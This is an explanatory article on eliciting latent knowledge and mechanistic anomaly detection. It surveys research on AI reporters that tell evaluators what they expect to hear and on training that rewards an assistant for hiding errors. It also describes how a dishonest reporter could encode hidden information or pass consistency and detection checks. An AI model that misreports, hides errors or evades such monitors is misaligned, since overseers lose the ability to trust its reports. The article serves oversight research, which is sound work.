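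**Computation time.** The human simulator must do inference in the human model, whereas the direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables and an answer depends on a large share of them, even looking up the answer takes a long time. Imitation could then be faster, unless the training questions were hard to answer by imitating people but easy to answer from the predictor's state. Encrypted messages would not work, because neither reporter could decode them. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones because someone might still devise suitable questions.

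**Downstream variables.** The predictor computes the events that cause the final picture before it computes the picture itself. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen, which rips after the diamond has gone. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the picture will reveal the theft. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on later parts of the computation.

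The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera so well that nobody could notice, then decides whether to take the diamond. After the tampering but before the decision, the predictor can conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not that it will be. A reporter under pressure to answer early would do well to report what people will believe and say "safe" immediately.

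One way to detect a human simulator is to attach the reporter to a different predictor. A direct translator depends on how its original predictor stores information, so it should produce nonsense. A human simulator needs only the actions and the picture, so it would work with many predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to testing a Chinese translator with a recording in Klingon, where a translator who interprets it fluently is making things up. A human simulator could still pass the test by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. It would have to store a description of the predictor, but that description may be short, just as a few physical laws can describe an enormous simulation.

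**Consistency.** A false answer may look reasonable on its own but fit badly with answers about other situations. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief. The system's actions include repeatedly accessing one location in its memory, which looks harmless but creates a 49% chance of tampering with the camera. The predictor represents this, so it forecasts a picture of a safe diamond about half the time. People don't know that the memory access can affect the camera, and they put the chance of tampering at 1%.

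When people see the diamond in the picture, they consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in about 25%, but hardly ever both. If the two answers were independent, it would report both about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected for independent answers. The human simulator's answers are strongly negatively correlated because a person needs only one explanation for the surprising picture, and training could penalise such correlations.

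A more elaborate human simulator could identify which correlations would expose it and adjust its answers to remove them. This requires identifying where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice the size of the human's might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human's model, this disguise still takes much less computation than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues consider the argument far from conclusive. If a reporter can't predict which other situations will be used to check its answer, it might have to prepare for a huge number of them, and honesty could then take less computation.

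### The prize contest of 2022

The contest offered $5,000 for any training method that withstood all the counterexamples published so far, and up to $50,000 for an especially promising idea or one that could be broken only with a new insight. The deadline was 15 February 2022. A proposal had to survive several unfavourable conditions at once, though it didn't have to solve the problem. The predictor's net could be arbitrarily larger than the human one and still have a short description. Imitating people could be easy, and their mistaken beliefs could become predictable before the truth did. Some kinds of tampering could also be impossible to uncover by any later action.

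The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest received 197 proposals. The organisers awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won $50,000. Most proposals explored ideas the organisers had already considered, though some contained new tricks or counterexamples.

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI model with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's activations or defending the sensors. Honest answers should help because they contain information about what is really happening, while the human simulator's answers contain only what a person would conclude from the footage.

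The reporter could, however, pass on the same information in code. For example, it might vary its wording so that each phrasing stands for a different fact. Restricting the answers to a few options and requiring them to be consistent makes this much harder. But the reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The organisers could rule out irrelevant questions like that one, but where tampering is possible, the footage also leaves open many relevant questions that they couldn't all rule out, including whether anyone tampered. The reporter could choose its answers to these for the information they encode, whether or not they are true.

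Sam Marks, another winner, proposed penalising sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a thief puts up a false picture in front of the camera, moving faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. Almost nothing differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers, but the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty requires a measure of how similar two situations are, and the obvious way to get one is to compare the predictor's activations. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change in the activations but may be a large change in the world. The direct translator's answers would then jump too.

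Abram Demski proposed altering the predictor's state until the reporter changed one of its answers, rerunning the rest of the computation, and asking people whether the other answers still made sense. If the reporter reads the predictor's knowledge, then changing whether the thief escaped should also change where the diamond is. But a human simulator could treat any unusual value in one part of the predictor's state as a coded description of the imagined change, and answer as a person would if they assumed the change had happened. The smallest alteration that changed the reporter's answer would then be one that put such a value there, and all the other answers would look sensible.

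Several winning proposals, including Derek Shiller's, train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. Honesty may be the easiest option when the predictor is simple, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment. Machine learning researchers commonly hope for something similar, that a model which is honest early in training will stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, completely different way of making forecasts, as if a model that tracked cells in the Game of Life also began to track objects. Even if the predictor barely uses the new method at first, the reporter needs a whole new component to translate it. Adding a human simulator for that part may be easier, and the reporter would then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

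Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer suggested compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version would have to contain enough to answer questions, but not enough to reconstruct the footage and work out what people would believe. In the counterexample, the compression method imitates a person and stores the resulting beliefs. The simplest way to do this involves listing every possible world, and the Alignment Research Center was not sure that any practical version exists, so this objection is weaker than the one to complexity penalties, which requires only a predictor that is hard to translate.

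Every main group of proposals met a counterexample, but most of these counterexamples depend on the assumption that imitating people is much simpler or faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. If it is, a human simulator can include a disguise and still be simpler or faster than the honest reporter. If translation is usually easy in real networks, many of the rejected penalties could work.

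### Are the counterexamples too far-fetched?

A vault whose 50,000 actions are all fixed in advance is hard to take seriously as a forecast. Astral Codex Ten warns readers that many of the objections will seem speculative, nitpicky or bizarre. The Alignment Research Center says it claims only that the failures it describes are possible, and does not estimate how likely they are. A critic could reasonably ask why anyone should reject a useful method because of a situation that may never arise.

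Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works on today's systems may fail soon after AI surpasses people in important areas, possibly without much warning. If progress is fast, there may be little time to find a replacement. They therefore prefer a method that works whatever the predictor has learned. They also think such a method might be easier to find than one that merely works in practice, because researchers can test ideas against simple imaginary cases instead of waiting for experiments on complicated networks.

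This is a good reason to look for a method without counterexamples, but not to discard every method that has one. Christiano and colleagues agree that training on easy questions might be enough. If they had to protect a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails will probably repeat what people already believe, so one that reports tampering when the others don't deserves attention. This reasoning no longer holds if training rewards any of the reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing.

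Other critics think the approach isn't pessimistic enough. Astral Codex Ten quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects an AI's abilities to improve suddenly at some point and its concepts to change with them. A reporter trained on the old concepts might stop working just when people needed it most. A reporter that kept up would have to be very capable, and people would need some way to keep it honest. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. In April 2022, after about nine months of work, his co-author Mark Xu thought there was about a one in three chance of solving the whole problem.

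### Why the answers are consistent

The idea that Christiano and colleagues found most exciting builds on the consistency checks by examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11, and both reporters can give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because it reports what the predictor represents, which is an object that stays where it is, while the human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that a person would find coherent.

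A reason, in this sense, is roughly a way to verify that the answers are consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole system on many inputs and check, but there may be a much shorter one. Suppose one neuron represents "diamond in the room at 10 minutes", another represents "diamond in the room at 11 minutes", and a strong connection links them. We can then use that connection to explain why the two answers usually agree, without running the rest of the network.

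Training could then search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and prefer short reasons. The direct translator's consistency might follow from a few connections inside the predictor. The human simulator's consistency would need a longer explanation, covering both the patterns in the footage and how the reporter turns them into a coherent story. Training could also prefer reasons that depend on the predictor over those that depend on the reporter, though Christiano and colleagues did not know how to define this difference.

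They also suggest treating consistency as evidence. Suppose the predictor and the people are describing the same reality, and the reporter matches their concepts correctly. If this makes the reason that the search found for the consistency much more likely than it would be for a reporter chosen at random, the consistency supports the reporter. A reporter that contains a procedure for finding coherent stories would give consistent answers whether or not they were true, so its consistency is poor evidence, like matching statements from two witnesses who agreed on their story beforehand.

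This could be harder to get around than an ordinary consistency check. A reporter might contrive consistent answers, but they would then often be consistent because of its calculations about what training rewards, not because of anything the predictor represents about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the proposal was vague, and that they had no good answer to what a reason is or how training should use one. Later work on mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to the reason behind the picture of the diamond instead of the reason behind a reporter's answers.

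## Why correct feedback does not guarantee an honest model

Christiano and colleagues examined training methods one at a time and found a counterexample to each. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) look for limits on all methods that train a model by giving feedback on its answers. They make the problem easier than it is in practice by assuming that the model and its developers share the same concepts and that the feedback during training can be perfect. They prove that such training may still produce a model that reports what its evaluators would conclude.

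### Diagrams of what each party observes

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of variable, one for an agent's decision and one for its utility, the reward it receives. The arrows into the decision come from whatever the agent observes beforehand. The diagram does not specify the probabilities of the decision. The agent's policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, determines them.

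An AI weather reporter, for example, might read the instruments at a remote mountain station and say whether it is raining there:

rain → instruments → answer → reward ← rain

The rain affects the instruments, the system reads them and answers, and the reward depends on whether the answer about the rain is correct. Developers can give this reward only if they can find out about the rain themselves. The rain is an observable variable if they have a colleague at the station who can tell them about it, and a latent variable otherwise, even if the instruments make the answer obvious to the AI system.

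Another example is a model that judges whether computer programs are correct, with a human engineer checking its answers:

program → answer → reward ← engineer's verdict ← program

Here the program's correctness affects the reward only through the engineer's verdict. The engineer may judge every program in the training data correctly and still miss subtle faults in programs written to deceive.

### Honest answers and true answers

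An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the agent's best guess. Write *Y* for the variable in question, *D* for the answer and *x* for what the agent has observed. The answer is truthful if *D* = *Y*. It is honest if no other value is more probable in the agent's own model of the world:

Pr_agent(*Y* = *D* | *x*) ≥ Pr_agent(*Y* = *y* | *x*) for every possible value *y*.

A football referee who trusts assistants who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong, because the referee lacks information. A referee who wrongly suspects the assistants of taking bribes and ignores their accurate reports will also sometimes make an honest mistake, but because of an inaccurate model of the situation.

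Developers can't reward honesty directly because they can't see the agent's probabilities, but they can reward true answers wherever they can check them. By Theorem 4.1, if the agent's observations determine the value of *Y* and the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always right, so a policy is honest about *Y* exactly when it is truthful about *Y*.

The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, two of the paper's authors. They showed that an agent which does almost as well as possible across many changes to its environment must have an accurate model of that environment. If its expected reward always stays within *δ* of the best possible, its probabilities differ from the true ones by at most some constant *C* times *δ*. When the observations settle the matter, the true probability of the right value *y*\* is 1, so

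Pr_agent(*Y* = *y*\* | *x*) ≥ 1 − *Cδ*.

When *Cδ* is below ½, the agent gives the right value a probability above ½. For example, if *C* were 5, an agent within 0.06 of the best reward would give the right value a probability of at least 70%.

This holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's decision affects only its reward. The weather reporter meets the second condition because its answer doesn't change the weather. The system that operates the vault doesn't meet it, because its actions move the diamond, but a separate component that only answers questions could.

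### Evaluators whose mistakes follow a pattern

So far the reward has depended on the truth. In practice it depends on an evaluator's verdict, *E*, and the agent earns 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess. The term is more general than "human simulator" because the evaluator could also be a program.

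An evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, in some training situation, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth, given what the agent observes:

arg max Pr(*E* = *v* | *x*) ≠ arg max Pr(*Y* = *v* | *x*),

where arg max means the value *v* with the highest probability. Theorem 5.1 says that if the evaluator makes such mistakes during training, every agent that earns the maximum reward there is dishonest. The proof is short. The reward pays for matching the verdict, so the best policy gives the most probable verdict. A capable agent has an accurate model of the world, so its own best guess is the truth, and in these situations it answers something else.

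Suppose the engineer misses a certain timing fault 90% of the time, and the model can recognise the fault. The model then earns the reward 90% of the time if it calls these programs correct, but only 10% of the time if it calls them incorrect. If the engineer instead misjudges a random 5% of all programs, the truth is still the most probable verdict, and an honest model earns the reward 95% of the time. Honesty also earns more reward than lying if the engineer misses the timing fault only 40% of the time and the model can't tell which 40%.

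The guarantee applies only to agents that earn the maximum reward. If 5 labels in 10,000 are wrong, an honest model loses 0.05% of the reward, so training that stops slightly short of the maximum might leave it honest. The proof also covers only the training situations in which the evaluator errs.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues studied the corresponding problem for actions. They compare the true value of what happened, *G*, with the value the evaluator would expect from the visible evidence, *G*_obs. The evaluator overestimates by max(0, *G*_obs − *G*) and underestimates by max(0, *G* − *G*_obs). Compared with the best policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the evaluator and has a higher average overestimate, and overjustification if it has a lower average underestimate but less true value.

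Their software assistant illustrates both. It gets 1 point for installing the first package and stopping, and 11 for installing both packages. If the second installation fails, the total is −4 when the log shows the error and, in this version, −5 when the assistant hides it. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the first package.

Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who finds no message about it in the log thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. The evaluator would then value the log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. Hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 on average, but its true value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. The table compares this with a harder case, in which the installation succeeds 10% of the time and the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely.

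| After the first package | Easier case: true value | Easier case: apparent value | Harder case: true value | Harder case: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the easier case, training on the evaluator's preferences leads to deceptive inflation, in which the assistant hides errors. The evaluator would prefer ordinary logging only if they thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely. In the harder case, the assistant should stop, but stopping looks suspicious. Training therefore leads to overjustification, in which the assistant makes a nearly hopeless attempt with full logging and wastes 3.5 points to show that it has hidden nothing.

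Lang and colleagues prove that when the same events always produce the same evidence, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that doesn't also look best. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. So if a policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, its average overestimate must be larger or its average underestimate must be smaller.

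Developers could try to correct for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators, giving the training method an exact model of the evaluators' beliefs. The corrected method found the best policy in three of four cases, while ordinary training found it in none. However, even unlimited feedback of this kind can leave several accounts of the evaluator's values equally plausible. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average of the values of success with and without suppressed errors. Training could therefore assign an extremely high value to success with suppressed errors, and the assistant would go on hiding them. In one of the three cases where the corrected method found the best policy, the theory predicted this kind of ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues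 attributed the good result to luck.

### When every verdict in training is right

Theorem 5.2 removes the mistakes. The evaluator's verdict is right in every training situation but wrong in at least one situation outside training. Slightly simplified, the proof compares two possible goals:

*U* = 1 if *D* = *Y*, and 0 otherwise

*Ũ* = 1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise

During training, *E* = *Y*, so the same policies are best for both *U* and *Ũ*. An agent that is extremely good at achieving *Ũ* in every situation therefore gets a perfect score in training, whichever of the two goals is used to score it. When it later meets a program that would fool the engineer, it gives the engineer's wrong verdict. A training method that might return any agent with a perfect score might return this one.

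The argument applies beyond question answering, since Friedl and colleagues derive it from a general lemma about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar comparison for agents that learn from a reward signal. Each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes a version that may be corrupted. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

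Suppose that baking cakes also produces the maximum reading. Cakes might be worth 1 and the shower 0, or the values might be swapped, with the reading for cakes being the corrupted one. The robot gets the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends 10 steps on these two activities, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 10. Dividing its time equally earns 5 in each, whereas a robot that knew which world it was in would earn 10. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, if any corruption is possible, no agent's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst agent.

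Limiting the corruption doesn't necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that allows for false readings and tries to maximise its true reward. Even when only two states are corrupt and many are good, the agent can end up staying forever in a state with almost no true reward, because nothing it observes shows which states are corrupt.

More information can solve the robot's problem because the robot doesn't know which rewards are real, whereas a model covered by the 2026 theorem may know the truth and not report it. The robot could, for example, ask someone in the kitchen for the true reward for showering. If at most *q* states give false information, a majority vote among more than 2*q* states gives the right answer. This works because the false readings depend on where the robot is. An engineer who misjudges a deceptive program will misjudge it wherever the engineer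 is, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that misjudgements by supervisors need different assumptions.

They also propose quantilisation, or choosing at random among all the states with high readings instead of taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common enough, the robot loses at most about 0.06 per step on average. In the vault, choosing at random among good-looking plans offers little protection once most of them are fakes.

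### What the theorem does not rule out

Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as showing that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Their theorem is narrower and applies to strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could return any of them. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that definition, because the evaluation simulator is one of the agents that training could return. The proof is still useful because it shows that a solution needs some reason for training to produce the honest agent when the simulator scores equally well.

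The theorem also shows only that an indifferent strategy may fail, not how likely it is to fail. A method that produced an honest model 999 times in 1,000 would still not guarantee one. The theorem does not apply if the evaluator would be right in every situation the model could meet. The assumption of shared concepts, however, makes the developers' task easier, because it sets aside the problem of ontology identification.

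Incentives can make honesty the best strategy, but only while a payment or choice depends on the answer. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Similarly, *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses an evaluator who knows a little about a question and chooses between two AI systems, one better informed than the other. In the equilibrium it describes, where neither the evaluator nor the systems gain by changing strategy, the better-informed system gives only true answers. Such incentives are not enough for Friedl and colleagues, who want a model that stays honest after training, when nobody is rewarding it.

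### Training that favours some models over others

Every training procedure has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some solutions before others that fit the data equally well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first, and experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers corrected some of the weaker model's mistakes. If the truth is a simpler pattern for the model to learn than the evaluator's beliefs about it, this bias makes an honest model more likely. Systematic mistakes in the training data are harder to overcome, because a simple rule such as agreeing with the user can fit them well.

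Harris and colleagues try to use the bias by including a description of the evaluator in each training example. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any in the data and hope that the model adapts its answers. In one experiment, a small language model had to classify a user's answer to a one-digit addition as right or wrong. Some simulated evaluators rewarded agreeing with a wrong answer more than correcting it, and others rewarded it less. Each example included a label for how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers gave the model a label for an evaluator who could not be swayed.

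With accurate labels, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. That average covers nine training runs. Harris and colleagues changed only the random seed (the source of chance variation) between them. In six runs the model learned to follow the label, and in three it stayed as sycophantic as the original model tended to be. So the same method and rewards produced models that behaved very differently under the new label. The task was also simple enough for the researchers to check every answer.

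Training a model to be honest in one narrow setting may make it honest in more settings than expected. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave both the original and the trained model long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only one expensive airline, and told them to keep it confidential. When questioned, the original model always denied having a secret objective, while the trained model almost always admitted it and rarely made a false confession when there was none.

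This is evidence of a useful bias, since the training examples contained no secret objectives. It is weaker evidence about latent knowledge, because the researchers had written the objectives into the model's instructions and knew the right answer. The training also left the model just as able to carry out its secret objective. Nobody has shown that a model that admits such instructions will also answer honestly about facts no person can check.

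### Using more than the model's answers

Friedl and colleagues prove their theorem for feedback on behaviour, and suggest also basing feedback on the model's internals. Two agents that give identical answers in training can compute them differently, and feedback from a method that detects the difference could favour one of them. Researchers are testing probes and systems that translate activations into statements. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), for instance, evaluates an observer model on cases where another model's training gives it an incentive not to report its beliefs.

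Access to a model's internals is not enough by itself. In the vault example, the direct translator and the human simulator both had this access, yet they got the same score in training. To tell them apart, developers need another difference between the two computations, such as what causes the answer, and a way to recognise it when they don't know the truth.

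## Mechanistic anomaly detection: asking whether an outcome appears for the usual reason

A guarded diamond and a successful fake produce the same footage, but for different reasons. In a November 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, which describes joint work with Mark Xu, Paul Christiano proposed testing for that difference. Overseers would collect cases in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe, find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts that footage, and check whether the same explanation covers each new case. They would not need to list possible tricks or understand the plan.

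### The usual reason for the picture

The forecast of an undisturbed diamond is a very specific pattern of millions of pixels, in which the camera views agree and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. A predictor is very unlikely to produce this pattern by chance, so something in its computation must account for it.

One explanation for this pattern is that training made the predictor match reality, where diamonds stay where they are. Christiano instead wants an explanation that ignores training and shows why the finished network's weights produce the pattern on inputs of this kind. A simple predictor might represent objects directly and have a built-in rule that they persist, while a more complex one might simulate light reflecting off atoms, so that the diamond's persistence follows from the simulated physics. Christiano hopes for a heuristic explanation, which is a non-rigorous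 argument that people can revise, and does not expect anyone to find a proof for a complex predictor. The proposal assumes that people can define and find such heuristic explanations.

The explanation for the trusted set, *π*, might be that the cameras keep registering light from the same stable arrangement of atoms. This explanation doesn't apply to a false image or to a replica, even one that matches the diamond atom for atom. The arrangement normally lasts because small disturbances can't change it, but a swap is an enormous disturbance that someone has engineered to leave it unchanged. Christiano suspects that nobody could steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason.

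In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, Ramana Kumar doubted this. He suggested that a predictor might track objects with circuits that match the human idea of a lasting object only on the training cases. A thief could exploit the mismatch, and *π* would still apply even though the diamond was gone. Christiano could not see how this would happen and asked for a concrete example. He added that if the predictor only forecasts the wrong picture, further training can correct it. Neither produced an example, and Christiano conceded that nobody can settle the question without a precise definition of an explanation.

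Kumar also called the approach unfalsifiable because it seemed to define what a predictor knows by which explanations apply. Christiano answered that people could try to refute it by looking for a network that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors even though no explanation distinguishes the tampering from the normal case. If researchers ever build the method, they can also test it on networks with planted backdoors.

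### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Factories have long used a simpler kind of anomaly detection. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Xu describes a manufacturer that measures every widget and sets aside any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The manufacturer doesn't have to define a bad widget, as long as the average one is good. But this works only if bad widgets have unusual measurements, so the same check on camera footage would miss a well-faked diamond, which looks ordinary on camera.

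Christiano therefore looks for outliers in how the model handles an input. Let *f* be a function that takes an input *x* and returns a number. It combines the AI model with some property of its output, such as how strongly the predictor expects the diamond to appear safe. Let *D* be the trusted set and E[*f*] the average of *f* over it. For a new input *x*\*, the quantity to explain is the deviation

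*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*],

and the question is how much of it comes from the reasons that make *f* vary within *D*. Suppose that *f* averages 0.7 on the trusted set, because thieves sometimes succeed in full view, and equals 1 for a new plan. The method has to account for the extra 0.3. If a locked door accounts for it, as in many trusted cases, the plan is normal. If nothing that operated in the trusted cases accounts for it, the plan is anomalous.

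An input can be unlike anything in *D* and still be normal in this sense. Xu gives the example of a network that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than any it was trained on. If it adds them by the same procedure, there is nothing to flag. But an innocuous-looking input can trigger an unusual computation.

Existing language models often produce the same behaviour in more than one way. When a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly, the model may lack the right answer, or it may have the answer but represent the character as ignorant or dishonest. When a model says that at least one of two statements is true, it may represent only one of them as true, and its answer doesn't show which. A good method, given many examples of behaviour produced by one mechanism, should detect when another mechanism produces it. Christiano suggested such pairs of mechanisms as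 practical tests, along with backdoors and small simulated worlds.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built a working method on a similar principle. They make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how each change affects the network's confidence in its answer to a new input and in the correct answers to trusted examples. If the new input and the trusted examples rely on the same parts of the network, these confidence levels should rise and fall together. If the levels don't move together, the trusted examples don't explain the new answer. Keenan and colleagues point out that people must trust the network's mechanism on the trusted examples as well as its output, and that such examples may be hard to obtain.

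### Leaving out every reason that might be bad

Real networks rarely produce an output for a single reason. A thousand rules of thumb might each contribute to the forecast that a picture won't change. The trusted set may also include a few cases of tampering, or the predictor may give tampering a small probability even where none occurred. The best explanation of the whole set would then include tampering as a normal mechanism, and a check against that explanation would not flag tampering.

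Christiano's algorithm deals with this by assuming the worst about any reason that is rare enough. In the simplest version, the diamond can appear safe for *N* separate reasons, with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but people who prepared the trusted set carefully may be confident that the bad ones have a total probability of at most *ε*. A set of reasons *S* is "plausibly good" if it accounts for nearly all of the effect:

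sum of *p*ₖ over the reasons in *S* ≥ (1 − *ε*) × (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ).

The true set of good reasons meets this condition, though many other sets do too. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, the algorithm goes through all the plausibly good sets and takes the one that explains the least:

score(*x*\*) = the smallest share of the effect on *x*\* that any plausibly good *S* explains.

A low score means the diamond may appear safe for a bad reason. When the system plans how to protect the diamond, it considers only plans with high scores.

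The table shows an invented example with *ε* = 0.001. The probabilities add up to 1, so a plausibly good set can leave out reasons with a total probability of up to 0.001.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Probability on the trusted set | Can a plausibly good set leave it out? | A new case with this reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thief comes | 0.60 | No | Passes |
| A locked door stops the thief | 0.30 | No | Passes |
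| A trapdoor catches the thief | 0.0991 | No | Passes |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.0005 | Yes | Flagged |
| A flood of foam stops the thief | 0.0004 | Yes | Flagged |

A set without the trapdoor accounts for at most 0.9009, which is too little to be plausibly good. Every plausibly good set therefore includes the trapdoor and explains a new case in which the trapdoor catches the thief. A set without tampering accounts for 0.9995, which is enough to be plausibly good. That set explains nothing about a new case of tampering, so the case scores zero and the algorithm flags it, even though nobody has labelled tampering as bad. The foam is a legitimate defence, but a set without it accounts for 0.9996, so the algorithm also flags a new case that involves foam.

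For a real network, the explanation *π* replaces the list. A sub-explanation keeps some of the mechanisms in *π* and ignores others, and it is plausibly good if it still explains at least 1 − *ε* of the behaviour on the trusted set. The Alignment Research Center stresses that choosing a sub-explanation has to resemble picking terms out of a sum. If a sub-explanation could be any sorting of individual cases into good and bad, someone could tailor one to any new input, which would make the score meaningless.

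### False alarms on honest plans

No value of *ε* catches tampering without also flagging the foam. Catching tampering requires an *ε* of at least 0.0005, and any value that high also lets a plausibly good set leave out the foam. A more cautious overseer who set *ε* at 0.1 would flag the trapdoor as well. In a more extreme example from Christiano, a billion equally common kinds of lasting object explain the pictures, and *ε* is one in a billion. The algorithm then can't distinguish any of them from tampering.

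Christiano considers this kind of false alarm manageable. One remedy is a cleaner trusted set. If better preparation reduced tampering to 0.00001, *ε* could be 0.0001, and a plausibly good set could no longer leave out the foam. Another is to have the AI propose plans with about the same mix of reasons as the trusted set, so that reasons rare in the trusted set are also rare among the plans.

Neither remedy helps with a defence that the trusted set doesn't contain. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond while people were collecting trusted cases. The diamond then looks safe in every trusted picture because nothing happened. If the system later stops a thief in some ingenious way, the diamond looks safe for a reason that is just as new as tampering would be, so the algorithm flags both the defence and the tampering.

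This is the central difficulty of the proposal, because people want powerful AI systems largely for problems that nobody has solved before. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, the user Vaniver gave the example of a new cancer drug, which can't cure patients for the normal reason if nobody has ever cured that cancer.

How useful the flags are depends on how often honest plans need a new defence, as some invented figures show. Among 10,000 good-looking cases like those in the table, the algorithm flags about 5 cases of tampering and 4 floods of foam, and people could investigate all nine. But if thieves change their methods so that 1,000 of the 10,000 cases need a new defence, the algorithm flags about 1,000 honest plans along with the 5 cases of tampering. People can't tell the honest plans from the tampering by examining the footage, because they already couldn't rely on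 it. If they reject every flagged plan, they lose the diamond whenever only a new defence would save it.

Researchers disagree about how common such false alarms would be. David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center from October 2023 to January 2025, described the obstacles to its plans in a series of posts that the Center announced on its blog. He expected an alarm whenever a thief used a slightly different drill. Others at the Center thought only something much stranger, such as a battle between swarms of tiny robots, would trigger one. Matolcsi doubted that this was a real disagreement, because nobody had a working algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

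Keenan and colleagues tested their method on a network trained on pictures of animals and vehicles. When they gave the network photographs of house numbers, these formed groups of their own, well apart from the normal pictures. Deliberately manipulated images and images containing a backdoor trigger also separated from normal ones. They take this as a sign that the method is general. It is also a little evidence that, for someone guarding a vault, distance from the trusted examples wouldn't show whether a case is malicious or just unfamiliar.

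Christiano gives several reasons for pursuing the idea anyway. A system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do better than people, because it could use plans too complicated for anyone to follow, provided the diamond appeared on camera in the familiar way. In some applications, people could examine whatever the algorithm flags. His main reason is that he thinks there are plausible ways to solve the problem.

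### Two sensors and their common cause

Overseers accept new ways of keeping a diamond safe, but they object if it looks safe for a new reason. In the interview with Filan, Xu says that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but can be there for any reason. In Vaniver's example, the patient may be healthy because of an unprecedented drug, but should look healthy because they are healthy.

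One way to get closer to this is to leave the planner out of the test. The planner proposes a plan, the predictor forecasts the footage, and an image classifier decides whether the footage shows a diamond. If the test covers only the predictor and the classifier, a new way of thinking up plans won't trigger it. Filan imagined a case in which the devil will spare the diamond only if the AI beats him at chess. The planner would have to do something it has never done before, but that wouldn't trigger the test because the test doesn't cover the planner. The forecast would still contain a game of chess, though, which no trusted case does.

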